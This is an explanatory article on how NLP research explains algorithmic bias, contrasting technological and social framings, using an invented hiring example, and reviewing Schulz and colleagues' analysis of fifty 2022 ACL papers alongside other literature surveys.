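# Technological and social explanations of algorithmic bias in NLP research

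## What it means to blame the data, the system or society

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for working with human language, such as search engines, machine translation, voice assistants, filters for abusive posts, programs that sort job applications and the large language models behind chat assistants. Some of these systems treat social groups unequally, which researchers call algorithmic bias. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) give two examples in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*. Software that marks words as nouns or verbs makes more mistakes on the writing of people under 35 and of ethnic minorities, and a translation program turns a Turkish sentence with gender-neutral pronouns into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse".

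People who report such a pattern usually also explain it, and their explanations tend towards one of two framings. A *technological framing* places both the cause and the remedy in the training data, the model or its design. A *social framing* places the cause in social conditions, institutions, development priorities or the way people use a system, and treats the system as one part of a larger arrangement. Most NLP papers on the subject attribute the pattern to the data or the model. Whether this is correct depends on the case, and judging a case requires some knowledge of how these systems are developed.

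### How developers build a language system

Developers first collect text or, often, reuse a dataset that somebody else collected. For many tasks, annotators then label each text, for instance as "abusive" or "not abusive". A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match the labels, by a measure the developers chose. The developers evaluate the finished model on examples they kept out of training. They may also test it on a benchmark, a shared dataset that many teams use to compare their systems. Finally, they deploy the system by setting cut-off scores, designing a user interface and running it on new text. Suresh and Guttag note in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019, revised 2021) that the people who wrote this new text may not resemble the people whose text was used for training.

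In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict very large amounts of text, which needs no annotators because the text itself contains the answers. Developers add human judgements afterwards, in post-training, by using chosen examples and ratings to shape how the model answers.

### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians call an estimate biased if, on average, it is too high or too low. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy is biased but treats nobody unfairly. Hovy and Prabhumoye likewise treat bias as neutral in itself. It can be a prior, the expectation one holds before seeing evidence, and it becomes a problem when it persists despite contrary evidence or when someone applies it where it does not belong. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic with a program that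 groups texts by their vocabulary, and found that some researchers regard bias as a statistical parameter to tune.

In ethics, the word "bias" implies a judgement. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups", and *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) adopts this definition for NLP. Papers on social groups mostly use "bias" in this ethical sense, to mean systematic differences in how a system treats or represents those groups.

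Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish two meanings of "biased data". Data have a statistical bias when they misrepresent the world as it is, because the sample leaves people out or the measurements are wrong. They have a societal bias when they accurately record a world that is itself objectionable. One of the paper's examples is software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its developers want to predict crime but only have records of arrests, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate that group's offending. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias, but the figures would still reflect social arrangements, including decisions about what counts as a crime. Mitchell and colleagues warn that there may be no technical solution for societal bias.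 A paper that blames "biased data" may therefore mean either a faulty sample, which a better sample would fix, or an accurate record of an unjust state of affairs.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a now-common distinction between two kinds of harm. An *allocational harm* occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. A *representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or ignores a social group. A search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records beside African American names can cause both. The advertisements spread a stereotype whether or not a lender sees them, which is a representational harm. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of them, the harm is also allocational.

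### One application, followed along the chain

Suppose a hospital group uses a program to rank 400 applications for a ward coordinator post, and a recruiter reads the top 50. One well-qualified applicant writes in the cover letter, "I be training the new staff." In African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, this "be" marks a habitual action, so the sentence means that the applicant regularly trains new staff. The program ranks the letter 140th, so the recruiter doesn't read it. The program would have ranked it 30th if the applicant had written "I regularly train the new staff."

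That low rank stems from recruiters' beliefs about language. Linguists use the term *language ideologies* for shared beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct or respectable, and Blodgett and colleagues stress that such beliefs often turn into beliefs about the speakers. In the invented case, recruiters had long considered the habitual "be" a mistake and the people who used it careless. The company behind the program trained it on old application letters, few of which contained the construction, and used the recruiters' marks from one to five as labels. Because the recruiters had marked the construction down, the program learned to associate it with low marks. The company then evaluated the program against more marks from the same recruiters, so penalising the construction made it look *more* accurate. The people the hospital hires this year will supply training data for the next version.

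A *causal chain* runs from social conditions through dataset choice, labelling, training and use to a discriminatory outcome. Someone who looks at only one link will diagnose the problem there and propose a remedy for that link.

| Link | What it would name as the cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Social conditions | Employers and schools treat the construction as an error | Change hiring norms, teaching or the law |
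| Choice of dataset | Too few letters from speakers of the variety | Collect more of them |
| Labelling | Recruiters' marks stand in for competence | Use another label, or raters who know the variety |
| Training | The model leans on the phrase harder than the marks warrant | Change the training objective or limit the phrase's influence |
| Evaluation | A single accuracy figure hides the penalty | Report results by group; test pairs of letters that differ only in the phrase |
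| Use | The recruiter never opens letters 51 to 400 | Read every letter, or stop ranking |

These remedies are not interchangeable. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two examples. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the gap shrinks. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, so he adds many more women to his dataset, but nothing changes because the problem is in his labels, which are human ratings. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, a function *s* determines who enters the dataset, and another function *t* turns the quality of interest, *Y*, into the recorded label, *Y′*. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*. At the hospital, it could even do harm. If the same recruiters marked more letters from speakers of African American English, the model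 would learn the penalty from more examples.

Changing the label is also difficult, because the obvious substitute, job performance, can be observed only for people the hospital hired. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Cause, responsibility and the place to intervene

Papers often move from what caused a behaviour to who is responsible for it, and then to what someone should fix, as if these were one question. The hospital case shows why they are separate.

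The applicant's outcome had at least two causes, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the recruiters had marked the old letters fairly, the applicant might well have reached the top fifty, and if the recruiter had read all 400 letters, the rank would have mattered much less. Asking for *the* cause means asking someone to pick one, and the choice depends on the comparison. If we compare the applicant with one who avoided the phrase, the difference lies in the marks and in what the model learned from them. The cut-off is the difference if we instead compare the hospital with another that runs the same program but reads every letter. Two researchers can therefore name different causes while agreeing on the facts.

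Responsibility depends instead on who could have foreseen the result, who had the power to check it, and who gained from it. The hospital may have to answer for relying on a ranking that it never tested, even though it wrote none of the code. For the language ideology, there may be no culprit. Philosophers call this structural injustice, meaning injustice that is produced by social practices and positions and can persist when no individual is prejudiced. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, reports critics' concern that the abstract term "algorithmic bias" makes harms look like accidents, and that purely technical repairs blur who is accountable.

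The best place to intervene is not necessarily where the problem began. The hospital cannot reform the schools, but it can have someone start reading every letter tomorrow. Suresh and Guttag allow that developers may counter even a historical injustice by deliberately over- or under-sampling, so that the training data no longer reflect the world they came from. A problem with a social cause can therefore have a partly technical remedy. The penalty may have started elsewhere even if a patch to the model removes it, and other action may still be needed. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) argues for a collective duty both to counter biases in software and to remedy their societal origins.

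### Four ways of sorting the sources

Four lists of the sources of bias are in common use, and they cover different parts of the chain. The oldest is Friedman and Nissenbaum's, from 1996. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, *pre-existing* bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, *technical* bias arises from technical constraints, and *emergent* bias arises in the context of use. The recruiters' distaste for the habitual "be" is pre-existing. If the hospital discarded letters using a program meant to set the order in which they are read, the resulting bias would be emergent. The scheme covers both ends of the chain, but it doesn't separate sampling, labelling and training in the middle.

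*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) concentrates on that middle and defines *predictive bias* mathematically. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $A$ a human attribute such as age or dialect. An *outcome disparity* exists when the distribution of predictions given the attribute, $Q(\hat{Y}\mid A)$, differs from an ideal distribution $P(Y\mid A)$. An *error disparity* exists when the distribution of the error size, $|Y-\hat{Y}|$, varies with $A$. Either disparity counts as predictive bias, but always relative to an application, so the same model may be biased in one setting and unbiased in another.

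They trace these disparities to four origins:

- **Label bias:** the labels are wrong in a way that varies with the attribute.
- **Selection bias:** the people behind the training text differ from those the system will serve.
- **Semantic bias:** the numerical representations of words carry unwanted associations.
- **Overamplification:** the model exaggerates a difference that was already in the data.

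Shah and colleagues illustrate overamplification with image captions. In one dataset, 58% of the captions with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time. The learning process added the extra five percentage points, so Shah and colleagues can cite this example against the claim that technical countermeasures are merely cosmetic.

Society enters this scheme as background and through the ideal distribution, which somebody has to choose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is a moral one and that today's proportions, for instance of men and women in computer science, may not be the ideal. But the four origins include neither social conditions nor what users do with a prediction, and the paper uses the term "social-level mitigation" for better documentation of datasets and models. The definition also fails to detect unfair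 marks in the hospital case. If $Y$ is the recruiters' mark, a program that reproduces the marks perfectly has no error disparity, so someone has to know from another source that the marks are unfair.

Hovy and Prabhumoye keep a similar core of sources (data, annotation, input representations and models) and add a fifth, *research design*. It covers the choices that come before any dataset: which languages researchers study, which tasks they take up because data happen to be available, and who belongs to the research groups. Their list therefore includes development priorities, which the other three leave out. The countermeasures they suggest are soft: researchers should name the language they work on even when it is English, and ask whether they would pursue a project if the data were harder to get. They still treat the social world mainly as something that data reflect, and their list largely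 leaves out institutions that misuse a sound system.

Suresh and Guttag, who wrote for machine learning in general, give the longest list. Each "bias" in it names a *source* of harm, which can confuse readers used to the other sense. *Historical bias* arises when even perfectly sampled and measured data would lead to harm because of how the world is or was. *Representation bias* concerns who is missing from the data, and *measurement bias* concerns features and labels that are poor proxies for what they stand for. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that differ, *learning bias* from training choices that widen gaps, *evaluation bias* from unrepresentative benchmarks or badly chosen metrics, and *deployment bias* from a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. Every row of the hospital table fits one of these categories. The scheme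 has no named source for the decision to build this system rather than another, although Suresh and Guttag do say that it is sometimes better not to deploy at all. Hovy and Prabhumoye object that the scheme leaves out modelling. They are criticising the first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), which had six sources and no learning bias, though even that version placed aggregation bias in model construction.

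### Two poles and the papers between them

All four of these lists mix technological and social explanations, as do most papers. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* leans heavily towards the social, since it defines biased language as language that creates or reinforces inequitable power relations, but it offers a research method for people who build NLP systems. A more technological paper may open with a paragraph on discrimination in society and then spend its remaining pages on reweighting a dataset. Jarrahi and colleagues found the same mixture in AI research at large, where technical and sociotechnical conceptions of bias ran across all four of their themes, from data and algorithms to applications and ethics.

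Labels are especially hard to classify as a technological or a social source of bias. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) observes that blame often falls on raw data, while several of the papers it covers find the bias in how researchers categorise people or obtain annotations. A flawed label looks like a data problem because it sits in the dataset, but it is also a judgement that a particular person made under particular instructions, and any explanation of that judgement will soon involve society. To place a paper between technological and social explanations, one has to look at what it names as the cause of the behaviour it studies and where it seeks a remedy, not just whether it mentions social conditions.

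## Fifty papers from 2022 and the causes they name

In *Moving beyond harm*, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) looked for answers to those two questions, about cause and remedy, in fifty NLP papers. They work at the University of Amsterdam, Schulz in logic and Lanzing in philosophy. They wanted to check an old complaint that AI researchers treat discrimination as a design fault for engineers to repair. The most commonly cited cause was bias, either in the training data or in the system, and researchers who explained a system's bias mostly attributed it to the data. In 49 of the fifty papers, the main contribution was a technical solution or a way of measuring bias. This finding about remedies is more reliable than the one about causes, which depends on how two readers labelled short quotations, and some of those labels are debatable.

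### From the archive to a sample

The papers come from the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' online archive of proceedings from the field's main conferences and many workshops. Schulz and colleagues chose only papers from 2022 because NLP changes quickly and a one-year snapshot makes later comparisons easier. They call their method a critical interpretative review. They state their selection rules, as in a systematic review, but look for patterns in how researchers argue and do not try to cover everything.

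The reviewers searched titles and abstracts for ten words: "stereotype", "stereotypes", "bias", "fairness", "injustice", "discrimination", "disparity", "disparities", "equality" and "equity". After they removed duplicates, 646 papers remained. Two readers went through the abstracts and kept the papers that dealt with unethical behaviour by an NLP system. When they disagreed or could not tell from the abstract, they read the introduction and talked until they agreed. This left 207 papers, from which the reviewers drew fifty at random. On closer reading, 14 of those fifty did not fit, so they replaced them with other randomly chosen papers.

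The review reports 84,000 ACL publications from 2022, which cannot be right. For *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, another review, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) downloaded the records of the entire Anthology and counted 105,862 papers, of which 67,319 dated from 2014 or later. The 84,000 figure is probably the size of the whole archive at the time of the search. The error does not affect the sample, since all fifty papers on the published list date from 2022.

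### Three questions, with causes in layers

Two readers then went through the introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, along with any other passage that contained a search word. They used ATLAS.ti, a program for attaching labels to passages of text, to label how each paper describes the problematic behaviour, what causes or mechanisms it gives, and what solutions it proposes. They started with very fine-grained labels and merged them as patterns emerged. They also marked which solution the paper itself worked on, to distinguish it from solutions recommended only in passing.

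For the second question, the readers first labelled whatever the authors gave as the cause of the system's wrongful behaviour. So many authors answered "bias" that the readers added a step, asking what had caused the bias in the system. The labels fall into four groups.

| Group | Given as the cause of the wrong | Given as the cause of the system's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Biased or limited training data | Biased or limited training data; biased annotators |
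| Technology | Bias in the system; impaired performance; a technical fix for some other problem | Limited model capacity; the loss function; other properties of the model |
| Research and development | Lack of investment in minorities; weak research methods; unsupervised automation | Lack of investment in minorities; subjective decisions; automation |
| Use | Naive use of biased systems | Does not apply |

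The loss function is the quantity that a training algorithm is designed to minimize. The entry about a technical fix covers cases such as differential privacy, a method that limits what anyone can learn about an individual from a trained model. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Victor Petren Bach Hansen and colleagues warn that differential privacy may hurt minority groups the most.

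A third layer covered the causes authors gave for flaws in the training, and it needed only one label, "societal bias".

### Biased data, biased system, wrong

Bias was the most frequently named cause of wrongful behaviour. Some authors located it in the training data and others in the system. Most of those who explained why a system was biased pointed to biased or limited training data. Very few located bias elsewhere or explained a system's bias in another way. Schulz and colleagues describe this account, in which flawed data produce a biased system that then behaves wrongfully, as "relatively straightforward and predominantly centered on the technology itself". They add that most authors never made clear what they meant by bias or how it led to the unethical behaviour.

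Society appears in these papers as an indirect cause, the source of bad data. *Roadblocks in Gender Bias Measurement for Diachronic Corpora*, for example, describes systems learning "societal biases embedded in human text". The scheme has no label for social conditions as a direct cause of the wrong. In the hospital example, it could include the schools and employers who treat the habitual "be" as an error only as the origin of the recruiters' marks. The reviewers built their labels from what they found in the papers, so the missing label reflects the papers more than any oversight by the reviewers.

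Few authors considered what gets developed or for whom, and few attributed bias to how the technology is used. One who did was Jinrui Yang, whose study with colleagues of implicit gender information in CVs says that "naive use of ML methods bears the risk of exacerbating bias". Schulz and colleagues found very little reflection on how technology and society interact, or on what determines development agendas and the choice of datasets.

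Jarrahi and colleagues found something similar when they sorted AI research into topics by vocabulary. One topic was NLP, where they report that researchers understand bias mainly as a feature of the input data, which in turn reflects social inequality. These researchers usually blame skewed or incomplete training data. Jarrahi and colleagues describe the topic as a whole and did not count papers, but they draw on a much larger body of work than fifty papers from one year.

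### The labels on two papers

*Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2022), one of the fifty papers, examines a method that trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Researchers had noticed that the small model often ends up with stronger gender stereotypes than the original. Ahn and colleagues tested for associations between gender and pairs of topics such as careers and family, or maths and arts. They write that if such a correlation exists, the model "intrinsically and perpetually causes representational harm".

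From that sentence, the reviewers took "bias in AI system" as the cause of the wrong. They also counted the sentence as a developed ethical claim with theoretical grounding, because it explains the harm and cites Blodgett and colleagues for the concept. At the second step, they labelled the paper's own finding that the increase comes from the small model's limited capacity and one term of the loss function. The remedy is a modified form of distillation. Ahn and colleagues look beyond the data, where the usual explanation stops, but every cause they name is technological.

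The other example, *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers* (Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews, 2022), is a study of the Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and Moroccan Arabic editions of Wikipedia. NLP researchers often train models on Wikipedia, especially for languages other than English, and tend to assume that speakers of the language wrote it. In the Egyptian edition, a single registered user had created over a million articles by filling templates with text from Google Translate. These made up 63% of the edition's content pages, according to Alshahrani and colleagues' conference poster. Even perfect translations would leave a problem, because the choice of topics expresses somebody's perspective and values, and these articles came from English.

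Schulz and colleagues quote a sentence from this paper about languages without large corpora, which often face "a lack of support in common NLP tools" and errors that stem from too little testing and use. They labelled it "lack of investment in minorities", in the research and development group. The label is reasonable, although the quoted sentence does not mention investment. Someone who read only the paper's finding would choose flawed training data instead, so the label depends heavily on which passage a reader picks. The paper could also support a label from the training group, and the scheme allows both.

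### Why the behaviour is wrong, and what to do about it

Before looking at causes, the reviewers asked whether authors present the behaviour as an ethical problem. More than two thirds use ethical terms, most often "harm" and frequently "fairness". The rest either call the behaviour "undesirable" or something similar without saying that it is morally wrong, or never describe it as negative. Terne Sasha Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, for instance, define bias only as an inclination or prejudice for or against something.

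Only 22 of the fifty papers contain any attempt to explain the ethical claim, while 25 cite non-technical work on the subject, so some have the citation without the explanation. Seven of the 25 cite Blodgett and colleagues. In the passage of *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* that the reviewers single out, Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues announce a test that captures "16 harmful stereotypes" but neither explain what is wrong with stereotyping nor cite non-technical work on the subject.

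A stricter reader would have counted fewer than 22. Schulz and colleagues accepted as an explanation a remark by Silke Husse and Andreas Spitz that biases in language models "promote structural discrimination in downstream tasks", meaning the applications that developers build on those models. The reviewers themselves point out that Husse and Spitz define neither bias nor structural discrimination.

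The papers mainly proposed technical remedies, especially measuring and mitigating bias. Many authors also recommended that people improve the annotation, document the dataset, involve domain experts or write guidelines. Schulz and colleagues observe that nearly all of these recommendations still aim to improve the system. They classified bias measurement separately from other technical solutions because it can also alert the public to a problem. But when authors gave awareness as a reason for measuring bias, they usually meant awareness among researchers. The apparent exception was a study of gender bias in the language model BERT by Sophie Jentzsch and Cigdem Turan, who wanted people in general to know the limits of such models.

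Only one paper, Anders Søgaard's *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, had a main contribution that was neither technical nor a measurement. It discusses rules for the development and use of NLP technology. The reviewers also quote Søgaard as an example of the data explanation, since he writes that disparities "may reflect data imbalances". He finds a cause in the data but seeks the remedy in rules about what the research community may work on. A single label of "technological" or "social" would have hidden this combination, so it helps to count causes and remedies separately.

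"All but one" is probably a slight exaggeration. The audit of Arabic Wikipedia measures who wrote the text, not how a system treats anyone, and it does not repair a system. It counts as bias measurement only if that category includes any empirical study of data. The study of CVs by Yang and colleagues raises the same doubt. Moving a few such papers into their own category would reduce 49 to 47 or 46, so the imbalance would barely change.

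### What the search could find

Half of the fifty titles contain the word "bias", counting two with "debiasing". "Bias" was one of the search words, and researchers who use it in a title will tend to use it in the introduction to describe the problem. The search therefore partly determined how often the study found bias named as the problem, which was the first coding step. It affected the second step less, because authors can write about bias without blaming the training data for it.

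Schulz and colleagues considered whether their list of ten search words was incomplete. They argue that reading the papers closely would have revealed any important missing term, and that it revealed only one, "harm". But they could closely read only papers that the search had already found. It would have missed a paper about speakers of a neglected language if the abstract used words like "dialect", "low-resource" or "underserved" but none of the ten. Such papers are also the most likely to blame development priorities, so the search may have made a rare explanation look rarer than it is.

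Since 14 of the first fifty papers did not belong and had to be replaced, the readers may also have thrown out papers that did belong. Schulz and colleagues think this is unlikely, because most of the 14 mentioned social impact in the abstract and never returned to it. This suggests that authors use social impact as a selling point, and that those who take it seriously would probably not leave it out of the abstract. The argument is plausible for papers that matched a search word. If the same proportion of the whole pool does not belong, only about 150 of its 207 papers concern discrimination, so the fifty are a larger share of the relevant literature than the size of the pool suggests.

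The Anthology also leaves out conferences on ethics and society, such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Schulz and colleagues answer that these conferences are not specifically about NLP. They concede that some authors send their work on language technology there because of the social focus, and they plan to widen the search. Ghosh and Wilson's counts give a rough idea of how much the omission matters. Their query about bias in AI systems matched the title or abstract of 208 papers in the Anthology and 19 at FAccT. Even if all 19 had blamed society, they could not have changed what most researchers name as the cause.

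Schulz and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers naturally write about engineering. They distinguish NLP practitioners, who build the systems, from the field of NLP, which studies the technology in relation to the society that builds and uses it. They argue that the field should include work on other kinds of solution, and their sample suggests that this work is missing. But the sample comes from the Anthology, so it can show only that the work is missing there. If researchers are doing this work and publishing it elsewhere, the problem is that two groups write for different conferences, which calls for a different response than a shortage of work would.

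### What the labels can bear

"Bias in AI system" is the most suspect label, because it does not always name a cause. A hiring program that associates women with family may later reject a woman's application, and it makes sense to say that the association caused the rejection. Ahn and colleagues say that the correlation between gender and an attribute causes representational harm, but on their account a model that encodes the stereotype already misrepresents the group, so the "cause" and the "wrong" are the same thing. They also mention a separate risk when somebody adapts the model to predict occupations, and the bias would be a cause of that risk.

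The reviewers' label does not separate these uses, so some of the papers they list as blaming a biased system offer no explanation at that step, technological or otherwise. The informative answers come at the next step, where authors have to say why the system is biased.

Some of the quotations that illustrate the labels also fit them poorly. To illustrate "biased/limited training data", Schulz and colleagues quote Danielle Saunders and colleagues on machine translation, who warn of potential harm when a system's preferences for certain words or grammatical genders "reflect demographic or social biases". That sentence doesn't mention training data, and a reader looking for social causes might have labelled it as social. Two examples in the research and development group are about measuring bias, but the reviewers labelled them as causes of it. One is the finding by Sarah Alnegheimish and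 colleagues that the *evaluation* of bias is "extremely sensitive to different design choices when curating template prompts". The other is a sentence about unsystematic experiments from another paper by Akyürek and colleagues. Poor measurement can hide or exaggerate a system's bias, but it doesn't change how the system behaves. If these examples are typical, even fewer authors blame development priorities than the labels suggest.

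It is hard to know whether they are typical, because the review gives no agreement statistic, the usual measure of how often two coders working separately choose the same label, beyond what chance would produce. The two readers settled disagreements about which papers to select by discussion, which is normal in interpretative research, but the review does not report how often they differed on the cause labels or how they resolved those differences. A small inconsistency hints at the difficulty of labelling. Schulz and colleagues name a paper on job advertisements by Conrad Borchers and colleagues as the only one that refers to harm during the production of AI systems, but elsewhere they name Søgaard's as the only one on discrimination through production.

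Another limit is that the labels record what authors mention, regardless of the evidence behind it. Ahn and colleagues varied the number of layers in their model and removed terms from the loss function one at a time before they attributed bias to either. The quoted statements that attribute bias to data are much more tentative. Bum Chul Kwon and Nandana Mihindukulasooriya write that social biases "might have been present" in the training text. Bashar Alhafni and colleagues write that human-generated data "is considered the main source" of such biases, and Søgaard uses the word "may". These are only a few quotations that the reviewers chose as illustrations, but they read like background assumptions that authors repeat before turning to their own topic. A count of mentions gives such an assumption the same weight as an experimental result.

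The sample is small, so these shares are imprecise. If we treat the fifty papers as a simple random sample, the 22 that explain their ethical claim are compatible with a true share of about 31% to 58%. Only one paper makes a non-technical contribution, but the true share of such papers could be as high as 10%. Both ranges are consistent with the main result, but a later study that found, say, 55% of papers explaining their ethical claim would not be evidence of progress.

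### Papers published since 2022

Repeating the exercise would be valuable because the fifty papers date from just before chat assistants came into wide use; OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The scheme has no label for post-training, so how often researchers today would name it remains an open question. No study seems to have applied the same coding of causes to papers from 2023 to 2026, though two reviews overlap with other parts of the exercise.

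Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from roughly ten years, up to January 2025, drawn from the ACL Anthology, FAccT and two general AI conferences. They coded definitions of bias and practical recommendations but not causes, and they deliberately excluded some research on specific reasons why biases might exist. Their result on remedies supports the same conclusion, with 163 of the papers, or 86%, introducing a new debiasing method or a new benchmark. This figure covers the whole decade, so it cannot show whether anything changed after 2022.

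Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, examined twenty papers from 2025 on cultural bias. He found clear normative reasoning in 45% of them and techniques grounded in literature from outside NLP in 45%, although the two groups may overlap. The corresponding shares in the Amsterdam sample were 44% and 50%. The similarity may mean little, because Bhandari coded somewhat different things, chose papers for their relevance until he had enough, and had so few that one paper changes a percentage by five points.

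He did not code causes either, but his summaries mention several. Senqi Yang and colleagues attribute failures on Eastern metaphors to Western-centric training data. Huihan Li and colleagues trace generic answers about less-documented cultures to imbalances in the pretraining text. The clearest case is a study by Amith Ananthram and colleagues, who found that models that interpret images perform better on Western pictures than on East Asian ones. They compared models built on Llama2 with models built on Baichuan2, a language model pretrained on more Chinese text. The Baichuan2 models showed less Western bias, even when the questions were in English. Like most of the researchers in the 2022 sample, Ananthram and colleagues attribute the bias to training data, but they tested this explanation with a controlled comparison.

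## Other reviews of the literature, 2020 to 2026

Schulz and colleagues coded fifty papers from a single year. Other reviewers have read more papers, from longer periods, but none used the same coding. They recorded harms, definitions, ideas about gender or vocabulary. Their findings fit the Amsterdam result that NLP researchers look mainly at data and models. But they offer descriptions and almost no counts on the causes of bias, so they support that result less firmly than the number of papers would suggest.

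### Harms that papers mention and harms that they measure

Blodgett and colleagues tried to read everything on the subject that had appeared before May 2020. They searched the ACL Anthology for "bias" and "fairness" and followed citations to and from the papers they found. They also checked the main machine learning, web and human-computer interaction conferences by hand, but found no additional papers there. They excluded work on speech and studies that use language technology to measure prejudice in texts or in society. For each of the 146 papers, they recorded which harm the authors gave as their motivation and which harm their technique measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

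| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or no motivation | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |

Thirty papers mention allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four present a technique for measuring or reducing it. Sixteen percent of the papers name both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational one, usually in an imagined résumé filter. Many of these use the imagined effect to justify the study but never measure it.

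This gap limits the causes of bias that researchers can find. A researcher who measures associations inside a model never observes a recruiter or a cut-off score, and so can trace bias only to the data or the model.

Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent ethical concern behind 32% of the papers, which were often motivated by performance instead. One of their examples is a 2020 paper on machine translation by Saunders and Byrne, who trace errors to an excess of some gendered forms in the training data and add that sentences about men are translated better. Ghosh and Wilson quote the same paper for a different failing, that it gives an example of gender bias without defining it. The Amsterdam reviewers would probably have counted it among the papers that blame the training data. Reviewers can therefore report quite different things about the same paper, most of them unrelated to how it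 explains the bias.

### Where researchers look for the source

Blodgett and colleagues found that nearly all of the 146 papers treat the system's predictions as a potential source of bias, and many also examine datasets. Few consider other decisions in development and deployment, such as how to define the task or what to tell annotators. One exception is Cao and Daumé's study of coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. They examined how systems reproduce the assumption that everybody is either a man or a woman.

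This part of the survey is closest to the Amsterdam question, but it gives no figures, only "nearly all", "many" and "few". A biased prediction is also usually the thing to be explained, as with some of the Amsterdam labels. The finding shows where researchers focused, which is weaker evidence than a count of the causes they named.

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, by Anjalie Field and three colleagues, reviews NLP papers on race. They searched the Anthology for "race", "racial" and "racism" and found 165 papers. They kept 79, dropping, for example, papers that only used "racist" as a label for abusive text or mentioned race only as a topic for future work. They coded each paper's task and main contribution. Twenty-two papers detect bias and eight try to remove it, while most of the others collect or analyse texts, develop models or take a position. The 79 papers are therefore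 not a sample of explanations for algorithmic bias, and Field and colleagues did not count the causes that papers gave for it.

They did gather examples of racial bias from every stage of development, and one bears directly on the data explanation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 200 programs that teams had submitted to a competition in sentiment analysis, the task of judging how positive or negative a text is. The organisers had given every team the same training data, yet the programs showed different levels of gender and race bias. The shared data cannot explain those differences, but the comparison does not show that the models caused them either, because teams could add other data or ready-made representations of words.

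Field and colleagues then turn to the people who create data, build models and use them. Of 2,695 author affiliations at five major NLP conferences in 2018, five were in Africa and 1,114 in North America. They also discuss face recognition, which researchers had shown worked less well on darker-skinned people. Partly in response, IBM compiled a more diverse dataset of a million photographs from the website Flickr without its users' explicit agreement, and some of them sued. Field and colleagues warn that NLP researchers could easily repeat the mistake by profiling social media users to diversify their text.

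A third review, *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022), covers 176 papers on gender bias and records, among other things, how each one theorises or measures bias. It marks only eight papers as treating the problem as an imbalance in the data, while 72 compare how often a system is right for women and for men. These labels describe what researchers take bias to be, and someone who measures a gap in accuracy can still blame it on the training data. The count of eight therefore does not estimate how many researchers blame the data, and it does not contradict the Amsterdam result.

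### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations based on their survey. First, researchers should ground their work in the existing scholarship on language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Second, they should state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Third, they should study how members of affected communities actually use language, and rethink the power relations between those communities and technologists.

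The last recommendation departs furthest from usual practice. Blodgett and colleagues repeat the objection that people who propose new datasets and better models as remedies assume the system should exist and leave decisions with those who already make them.

Blodgett and colleagues illustrate the point with an anecdote from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*. An Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for the voice assistant Siri noticed that the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and asked about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market. An audit of the training data could have shown that recordings of African American English were missing, but not why. Blodgett and colleagues attribute the "premium market" itself to the institutions and policies that denied Black Americans the chance to build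 wealth. The story is one employee's recollection, retold twice, so it is better evidence that such a cause is possible than that it is common.

### Why the share of papers with a definition varies so much

Ghosh and Wilson found no definition of bias in 155 (82%) of the 189 papers they reviewed. Bhandari found a concrete definition in 75% of the twenty papers from 2025 that he reviewed. The reviewers applied very different standards, so the difference between these figures is not evidence of progress.

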